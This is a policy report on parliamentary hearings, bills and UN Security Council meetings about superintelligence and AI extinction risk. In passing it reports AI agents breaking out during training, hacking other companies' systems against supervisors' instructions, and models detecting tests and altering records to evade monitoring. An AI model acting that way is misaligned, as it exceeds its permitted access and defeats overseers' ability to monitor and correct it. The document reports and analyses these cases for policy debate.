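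The human rights inquiry came closer to endorsing what its most alarmed witness, Roman Yampolskiy, wanted. On 17 December 2025 members questioned Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. According to the transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Yampolskiy said that no company had explained how it would control superintelligence and that the best course was never to build it. He said the bans, international cooperation and monitoring used for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "can all be reused".

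Lord Murray of Blidworth asked how anyone could stop superintelligence from being developed. Yampolskiy suggested that regulators look at the variety of the training data. He said a general system needs nearly all available data, while a system for biological problems might need only DNA. He admitted that this would at best delay the problem. Someone with technical training could have tested the proposal by asking about coding assistants, which have a fairly narrow use but come from models trained on very broad data. But the next question came from Sir Desmond Swayne, who had received a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the post, from an author he had never heard of. He asked how worried the witnesses were on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick said four or five, and told members not to let his answer put them off listening to "the 11s".

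Mollick also told members that in 2022 the best forecasters put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and insiders put it at 8 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in 2025. The forecasters underestimated what AI could do, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about whether AI would kill anyone.

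In September 2026 the committee recommended that a new AI bill prohibit, among other things, the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, with the details to follow a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee also wanted an independent regulator that could block the launch of dangerous systems. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute, which currently has no statutory powers and relies on developers' cooperation.

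A cross-party committee of both Houses had gone further than the 2023 inquiry by endorsing something close to Yampolskiy's main request. But the ban was one item in a long list. The report's summary dealt mostly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, and mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the report cites OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can override instructions. The committee had finished hearing witnesses in February, so it could not question anyone about the incident, which was its best example.

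The committee's chair by then was Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. Six days before the report came out, he had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill was the work of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. Critics could reasonably ask how open Sobel was to the other side. However, Lord Alton of Liverpool chaired the session with Yampolskiy and Mollick, and Sobel, as one of twelve members, could not have written the committee's report alone.

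The government missed the 14 November deadline, and its eventual reply committed to none of the main proposals. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports no promise of an AI bill, a new regulator or statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. It reports only that ministers would keep the existing framework under review.

At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, sounded much more worried than this. He was speaking to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other committees question the prime minister. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes him as warning that the world was near "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself without human control. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's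 presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham attributed his concern to recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and there is no sign that the human rights report influenced him. He also asked the companies to be transparent but did not propose a law requiring it.

### The House of Lords debates

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, without calling witnesses. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens human extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, records twelve peers speaking in under forty minutes before Lord Leong answered for the government.

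Five of the twelve cited Anthropic or its executives, but nobody from Anthropic was there to be questioned. Mistakes can easily go uncorrected in this format. Fairfax told the House that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and no one corrected the claim. Amodei had given that range for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which people might survive.

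Lord Leong didn't directly answer any of the three requests. He said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, that up to £15 million would go to research on keeping advanced AI controllable, and that the government wanted to regulate most AI "at the point of use". Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave developers a free pass. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. When Baroness Kidron later pressed him, he said he personally thought it would be very difficult for one bill to cover everything.

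Regulation at the point of use makes a bank or hospital responsible for the AI it uses. This seems the wrong place to intervene for extinction risk. In the Hugging Face case six months later, the agents broke out during OpenAI's own training and tests, before there was any customer to regulate.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe offered a model from outside arms control, the inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology that the government asked Mary Warnock to lead in 1982. Two years later, the inquiry recommended that no one keep a human embryo for research beyond 14 days. Parliament made this law in 1990, and it remains in force. The inquiry is a good example of what patient public deliberation can do when a new science frightens people. But a national rule was enough for embryo research because an embryo in a foreign laboratory posed no danger to people in Britain, whereas a superintelligence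 built abroad might.

The debate on 29 January was about an international moratorium. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee asked the government to treat extinction risk as a national security priority and to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence. She also mentioned that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who secured the debate, had suggested the ban on chemical weapons as a template (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The minister rejected the moratorium, saying that Britain could best protect itself from future harm by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026).

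That may be a reasonable answer to dependence on foreign technology or to hackers, but it does little about a system that someone else builds and cannot control. Hunt argued soon afterwards, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, that an arms race endangers even the countries that lead it, since they could lose control of their own military systems. The minister's best response would probably be that nobody listens to a country with no AI industry.

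### The Canadian ethics committee

The Canadian study began with the motion of 17 September 2025, and some of its sessions were more alarming than anything in London. On 26 January 2026 Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, asked Canada to make AI a cabinet-level priority, lead treaty talks, prepare for disruption at home and hold public hearings across the country. The Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026) gave him five minutes for an opening statement, then questioned him in timed rounds.

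Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked how to keep fear from driving policy. After hearing about chatbots, deepfakes and smarter-than-human systems, he concluded that Parliament might have to deal with the present harms first. Critics of extinction talk usually predict that it will draw attention away from those harms. One member's reaction proves little, but it fits Hoes and Gilardi's experimental findings.

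On 2 February the ethics committee heard David Krueger of the University of Montreal, together with Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Krueger said he had initiated the extinction statement of 2023. He told members that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that one way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Aguirre wanted a prohibition until the public supported superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Tegmark complained that AI faces less regulation than sandwiches, and asked for something like clinical trials before a company can release a product.

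Their requests differed in detail, but nobody on the panel thought the danger was small or far off. When a member asked, Krueger acknowledged that there are different perspectives in the field. Someone who doubted that present methods lead to superintelligence could have challenged his estimate that it was about five years away. An economist might have asked what destroying the chip factories would cost. Members are not specialists, and when a panel is one-sided, they have to find the objections themselves.

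They also had very little time. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked Aguirre whether the risks of AI compare with those of nuclear weapons, and the chair gave him 45 seconds to answer. Aguirre said that losing control of a superintelligence would be the counterpart of a nuclear explosion, then turned to present harms. He had no time to say whether nuclear controls would work for AI. A week earlier another member, Mr Thériault, had come closer to that question when he told Tessari L'Allié that nuclear weapons are visible and AI is a "black hole". Tessari L'Allié responded by talking about the rivalry between the United States and China, and nobody worked out what an inspector would look at.

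The ethics committee does not appear to have published a report on AI by December 2026. According to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026), the committee's chair complained in April that competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship were keeping it from the subject. A Canadian committee can require the government to respond within 120 days, but only to a report. Without one, the testimony remains in the transcripts.

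A different Canadian committee, the heritage committee, did finish a report on AI in April. The committee asked for clear labels on AI-generated content, according to CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026). It is much easier for a committee to finish a report on a narrow question that its members already understand than on one as broad as the future of humanity.

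### Campaigns that brief members

Campaigners can go to members directly without waiting for an inquiry. ControlAI is the clearest example. Fairfax thanked it for help with his speech of 8 January. In the same debate, Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick said she understood from its briefings that no technical solution was in sight, and Foster thanked it three weeks later. These acknowledgements are better evidence than a campaign's own totals because the members volunteered them on the record.

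The campaign's requests also seem to have reached Canada. On 1 December 2025, five weeks before Fairfax spoke, a witness told the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee that Canada should publicly recognise the extinction risk from superintelligence, begin negotiating an international prohibition, and prevent its development on Canadian soil. These recommendations are almost identical to Fairfax's three requests. A common campaign is the most likely explanation, although the similar wording does not prove it.

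Sobel's bill went further than a briefing, since ControlAI had written the legislation. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers it alongside similar efforts in the United States. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has also shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. That is the campaign's own account, and sharing a draft doesn't mean that anyone in those offices supports it.

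This is normal. The Institution of Engineering and Technology also sent peers a briefing for the 8 January debate, and companies have far more money for lobbying than ControlAI does. But members risk repeating one side's material without hearing it tested. Baroness Cass told the House that she could drop some of her quotations because other speakers had already used them. A committee session with a sceptic on the panel would have made better use of members' interest.

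Briefings seem to have worked best at getting the subject discussed. They have not yet persuaded the British government to accept a ban, which it declined to endorse in both January debates. They may have prepared MPs and peers for the incidents of summer 2026, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### When members have an incident or a bill

At an Australian hearing in October 2026, members had firmer evidence to ask about, in the form of documents and an admission. The hearing concerned OpenAI's breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Someone can check when a company found out about a breach, whom it told and which files were exposed, whereas members have no way to judge an opinion about what year superintelligence will arrive.

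An incident like this best supports requests for compulsory incident reports or outside testing, where the gap in the rules is plain. Members who want to ban superintelligence would need to argue separately that more capable systems would do something much worse.

The European Parliament cannot propose most laws, but its committees can rewrite those the European Commission proposes. In May 2023, two committees approved a version of the AI Act that added duties for makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. After negotiations with the member states, the final Act of 2024 required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves.

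The Act also binds American companies that offer their models in the European Union. Tegmark told the Canadian committee that OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe if the law passed, but then stayed. The EU's market is very large, so a smaller country could not be sure of the same result. But the European committees got further with foreign developers than the British and Canadian inquiries did, mainly because they could change the text of a law instead of recommending one.

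## From testimony to legislation in the United States Congress

Congress can compel American AI companies to testify and can write the laws that bind them, so a hearing in Washington could achieve more than the British and Canadian ones did. Senators have heard warnings about extinction since 2023, but by December 2026 Congress had passed no law that could stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

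### The hearings of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. Following a remark by Lindsey Graham, Senator Peter Welch said that "you don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license". Welch wanted AI to be licensed too, with independent testing. Altman called the comparison "a great analogy" (Kamel 2024, *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*).

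Welch was talking about power stations, though, not weapons. A company that wants to run a reactor has to show regulators how it would behave in a long list of accidents, and engineers can calculate, for example, how fast the core heats up if the pumps fail. Nobody can yet do such calculations for a large AI model, so a licence for AI would have to depend mostly on tests of the finished model. Altman later turned against licensing. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead.

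Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified to the Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023. Amodei concentrated on biological weapons and said that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large-scale attacks. Bengio asked for internationally coordinated research on defences against rogue AI. Russell's proposal, which has probably aged best, was that regulators should take off the market any system that copied itself or broke into other computers. Three years later OpenAI's agents broke into other computers, although a rule about products on the market might not have applied to agents that the company was still testing.

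Sceptics had more chance to speak at the "AI Insight Forums", nine closed meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held between September and December 2023. Schumer said that when he asked at the first forum whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. This is weak evidence of agreement, because someone who wants a ban and someone who wants a voluntary code could both have raised a hand. Bengio and Russell attended the forum on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December, as did Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks fears of extinction are overblown, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who opposes broad regulation of AI models. Guests submitted written statements, but the public couldn't watch senators question them.

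The forums led to a road map in May 2024, which called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence but did not propose licences. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Judiciary subcommittee, published a licensing plan, but it never became law. The proposals that passed were much narrower. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and the defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on very advanced AI. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a clause meant to keep states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators of both parties were evidently willing to let states regulate AI, even if they couldn't agree on a federal law.

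### Briefings and testimony in 2026

In spring 2026 two experts, one by video from Beijing, told senators that superintelligence could threaten humanity. The expert in Beijing said that no one has a scientific method for making it safe. The other said that public estimates of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe were not exaggerated, and that his own team's work suggested a much higher figure if development went unregulated. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026) calls this a committee hearing. But the summary is machine-written and gives the Beijing witness two different names, so it is weak evidence that this was a committee hearing. It may have been an informal event, which any senator can host.

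Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, arranged an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. He scheduled three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, notes that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. Privacy lets senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but nobody outside can check the answers, and in this case no company was there to dispute them.

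Two weeks later, on 30 September, the Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held a public hearing. Hawley, a Republican, chaired it, and Andy Kim was the senior Democrat. One witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit.

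In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research itself. He gives them about a 50 per cent chance of automating that research by the end of 2028. About a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and he expects automated research to use groups hundreds of times larger. People would then be like a company's board of directors, relying on AI employees to explain what was going on. Any AI employees with goals of their own would also be designing their successors.

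Kokotajlo thinks developers are becoming less able to notice such a problem. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test will soon be almost no evidence of how they behave elsewhere. The reasoning that models write before they act is becoming less reliable as evidence. Models are also getting good enough at hacking to alter the records of what they did.

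The Hugging Face case partly supports Kokotajlo, since the agents had apparently gone through alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. But according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and investigators could read this afterwards. So in the summer of 2026, reading what agents wrote could still reveal misconduct, though in this case only after the fact. Kokotajlo's fear depends on this method failing before anyone finds a replacement, and his date for automated research is, by his own account, a guess.

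He asked the subcommittee for much more transparency, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their compute for it, and suggested reducing that share to something like 10 per cent, with the rest of their compute going to customers and safety work.

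A limit on the share of compute used for AI research would delay a company less than it seems to if its total compute keeps growing. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research, and the limit is 10%. Its research compute would fall to 10, but if its total compute doubles every year, research would be back to 50 units in log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 years, when the total reaches 500. That delay may still be valuable if Kokotajlo is right about 2028. Regulators would also need a definition of AI research that a company couldn't get around by calling the same experiments safety work.

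The other witnesses were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Chris Painter of METR. Senators could ask Painter directly about the six days. Hawley stressed legal liability for harm, according to a viewer who commented on Kokotajlo's text. Kokotajlo thought liability was necessary but not enough, because the reward for being first is so large and penalties come long after the damage. Tucker and colleagues need to answer this objection because they would rely mainly on liability.

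### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders went much further than Kokotajlo. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and they introduced it on 23 September. The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the earlier version, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the sponsors' later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system had to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover an AI able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing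 the US government.

The change matters because existing chatbots already match people at a broad range of tasks, and the first wording might have banned them. The second wording is better but still leaves unclear which humans to compare a system with. A system could outperform an average adult in most fields and still be well below the best specialists. A test of whether a system could disempower humanity is closer to what people fear, but no one can run it safely, and to obey the law, a developer would have to know the result before training the model.

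The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by scientists, had rules and a review process in place. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

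The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on the president, who nominates the heads of departments. A president who disliked the pause could choose someone to approve loose rules quickly, while another could prolong it for years by never finishing the rules.

People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company. Sanders and Casar describe the prison term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but some of those penalties are harsher. US law sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in the unlawful development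 of an atomic weapon. A more important difference is that engineers know when they are building a bomb but may not know whether a large model they are training will count as superintelligence.

Several employees of AI companies supported the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support suggests that some people inside the industry want a ban, although a few signatures don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

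Like any national law, the ban would leave companies in China free to continue. The bill makes it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls, but as the sponsors describe it, the ban would not depend on other countries joining. Supporters could reply that American companies lead the field, so stopping them would slow progress at the frontier for everyone. This is plausible for a year or two, but after that it depends on how fast others catch up.

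Sanders defended his position in a Senate floor speech on 2 December, calling AI a "national emergency" and saying that it threatened "the very future existence of the human race". According to Common Dreams (2026), he also said that recent disruptions of air travel, banking and email might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns. These disruptions are good reasons to worry about infrastructure, but only indirect evidence about extinction. He conceded that his critics might be right, and said that he "would rather be safe than sorry". Critics who fear that a ban would give China the lead would use the same argument to oppose one.

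### Narrower bills

Sanders had already tried a different approach in March 2026, with a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. A data centre under construction is much easier to identify than an AI system that exceeds a legal limit on intelligence, but the bill would also have restricted data centres used for ordinary computing.

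Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would allow development to continue but require companies to submit advanced AI systems to an evaluation programme. The Energy Department, which is also responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, would run the programme. A developer that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the programme would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The bill lists loss of control and "scheming behavior" among the incidents it covers, and it defines superintelligence but does not ban it.

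The compute threshold lets developers work out before training whether the law applies. But they keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold covers less over time. The bill lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress has to approve it.

Testing before deployment would also have come too late for the Hugging Face agents. And if Kokotajlo is right that models will soon behave well whenever someone tests them, a pass would prove little. Industry critics would object that officials could delay useful products without being able to say what a safe model looks like. These are real problems, but a programme that starts with poor tests can improve them.

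The mildest proposal came from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines for organisations that deploy AI agents, though Common Dreams points out that these would be voluntary. The bill would probably attract more votes than the other proposals, but it would probably also change the leading developers' conduct the least.

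President Trump prefers voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that lets frontier developers share models with the government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also reports that he has plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar, and that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills.

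### The votes after the 2026 elections

All of these bills expire with the old Congress in January 2027, and Sanders plans to introduce his again. The new Congress will be very different, with Democrats holding 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting the independents who sit with them (WFTV, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*). After a recount in Minnesota, CBS News projected 260 House seats for the Democrats and 173 for the Republicans (*After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). That left two races in Louisiana, with run-offs on 12 December (Yoon, 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*).

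Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. Without them, a minority can keep talking and prevent a final vote. Overriding a presidential veto requires the support of two thirds of those voting in each chamber. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote the same way.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
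| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The 30 would fall to 28 if Democrats won both seats in Louisiana. Either way, they would need about one in six House Republicans to override a veto, but one in four Senate Republicans, so the Senate is the harder chamber.

A moderate bill seems likely to be able to win four Republican senators. 80,000 Hours mentions Hawley and John Kennedy among those who have pushed for action, and says that almost 80 per cent of Republican voters want AI safety rules even if they slow development. But it is optimistic to assume that all Democrats would support a ban. Some of the new members won conservative districts by a few hundred votes, and they may not want to begin their terms by voting to close an industry.

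Democrats could end the Senate's 60-vote requirement by a simple majority, but the president's veto would remain because it comes from the Constitution. Shortly before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, though he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

### Ways around a veto

Members usually make deals of this kind by attaching unrelated measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the yearly defence bill or the 12 annual appropriations bills that fund the government. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. That bill included a national programme for AI research.

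A must-pass bill is a good vehicle for modest measures. 80,000 Hours suggests using one to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests models. It also thinks large majorities in both parties might support protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports to Congress, and rules that make companies guard their models against theft. A ban on superintelligence is much harder to attach, because Democrats would have to risk a government shutdown over it. They also have other uses for their leverage, since their plans for the first hundred days include reversing cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and restoring tax credits for health insurance.

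The Senate majority also decides which measures reach the floor and can block the president's nominees, as CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026) explains. Senators could refuse to confirm any nominee for an AI-related post who would not commit to testing. They would have less power over an AI czar inside the White House, since presidents can appoint White House advisers without a Senate vote.

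Investigations need neither Republican votes nor the president's signature. Democrats will chair every committee from January, and committees can subpoena companies within American jurisdiction. If a company refuses, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena without needing the Justice Department's help. Committees could demand a full account of how agents took over part of OpenAI's research computers, or the experiments behind the company's claim that a new model design hardly reduced people's ability to monitor it. Such disclosures could satisfy most of Kokotajlo's request for transparency. His proposed limit on compute would still need a law or the companies' consent.

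80,000 Hours doubts that any of this will be enough and expects that only another shock at least as large as the Hugging Face attack would produce the votes to override a veto. It therefore wants people to draft good legislation now, before public anger makes careful work too hard.

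## What the Security Council and other international bodies can do

Even a strict American law would leave developers in other countries free to continue, so people who worry about extinction from AI also appeal to international bodies. The UN Security Council is the only one that can issue binding orders to every country, but the United States or China can veto them. So far, the two governments have made more progress by talking directly to each other.

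### What each body can decide

The Security Council has 15 members, of which five are permanent and hold a veto, and ten serve two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. To use its strongest powers, under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose sanctions, as it did on North Korea over its nuclear weapons, or authorise force.

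The threat doesn't have to come from an army. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It can also give orders to all countries at once. Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A request to the Council could probably yield at most a resolution of this kind, which might, for instance, require every government to license large training runs. However, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) says that thinking about how AI fits Article 39 is underdeveloped. It adds that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors, and AI often makes it hard to say who is responsible.

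A resolution needs nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member. An abstention by a permanent member does not block it. If the United States votes against a draft, the draft fails even if the other 14 members support it. Congress can override a president's veto, but the Council cannot override a permanent member's. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and either government could veto a binding order that affected them.

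The Council can discuss AI even though the United States dislikes the idea of global rules, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural decisions. The presidency rotates monthly among the members. The president proposes the programme, and nine votes are enough to put a subject on the agenda. A formal statement by the president on the Council's behalf is harder to get because all 15 members have to agree to it, even though it isn't binding.

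Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on matters such as AI are only recommendations. But it can set up new bodies, as it did in 1946 with the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and start negotiations on a treaty. In December 2016 it called a conference to ban nuclear weapons, although four of the five permanent members of the Security Council voted against doing so. The conference adopted a treaty the following July with 122 votes. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined this one. An AI treaty would probably also have little effect without the United States and China.

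Under a 2022 rule, the Assembly also has to hold a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. Supporters of an AI resolution could therefore force a vote they expect to lose and make the vetoing government explain itself to the whole UN. This might embarrass a government that claims to support controls, but it would hardly affect one that openly rejects them.

The G20, which brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, has no founding treaty and no staff of its own, so its leaders can offer only political promises. Two governments that negotiate directly can agree on anything from an informal understanding to a binding treaty with inspections, though the agreement would cover only them. In the United States, such a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An informal understanding between leaders needs no vote, but the next leader can drop it.

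### The Council's meetings on AI

| | July 2023 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | Britain | South Korea | France |
| Briefers | António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University | Bengio; Sam Altman; Dario Amodei; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |
| Main requests | Global rules and a new UN body | Human control of weapons; more safety research; wider access to AI | Testing standards; disclosure of incidents; licensing |
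| Resolution or statement | None | None | None |

At the Council's first meeting on AI, Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction and suggested a working group on AI, peace and security, which the Council never set up. Governments raised other concerns. China wanted to keep AI from turning into a "runaway horse", while the American representative objected to governments using it for censorship and repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In December 2024 the United States chaired a meeting at which members heard from Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of extinction risk.

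South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the September 2025 meeting, which Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the main event of his country's Council presidency. Bengio said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to build systems that would always follow instructions. Choi wanted smaller models that learn from less data, so that more countries could build them. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, urged the Council to govern AI as it had once governed nuclear weapons. But according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the American representative listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the fixations that he thought endangered progress.

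Guterres made the most specific request in 2025, when he asked for a binding treaty by 2026 against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In November 2026, at another Council debate, he was still calling for urgent negotiations on the treaty, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. Many governments find such weapons easier to imagine than superintelligence, so a treaty on extinction risk could easily take longer.

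The 2026 meeting was narrower. Jean-Noël Barrot explained afterwards, in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), that France had called it because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems that summer. He described it as the first step of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible. Before the meeting, a European diplomat cited in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond human control* had set the lower goal of drawing attention to the practical risks. The meeting did that, but RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that it produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. It is therefore too early to call the effort irreversible.

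### What the speakers wanted in September 2026

Amodei thought the Council should consider two dangers, the misuse of AI models and the loss of control over them. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he suggested members begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for evaluations that keep up with the technology and for common standards to test models for both dangers.

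These requests are modest. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make biological weapons with any tool, so a new ban would matter mainly if it also required companies to build models that refuse to help make them. None of the three suggestions would by itself stop a company from training a larger model. Amodei may have chosen them for that reason, since every permanent member could accept only a small proposal.

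Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions about AI alone, and that governments accountable to their people should shape those decisions. He told the Council that rival countries had cooperated over powerful new technologies before, and Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying that "this must be one of those times". An OpenAI executive had told reporters that Altman would ask for benchmarks to measure what AI can do and how good each company's safeguards are.

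Delangue thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers might have better systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries might have better systems than everyone else. He wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, defended open-source models, and warned against decisions based on fear. His company gains from openness, but its experience supports his argument. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it relied on a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Anyone who wants to restrict models that are good at hacking has to consider that defenders need them too.

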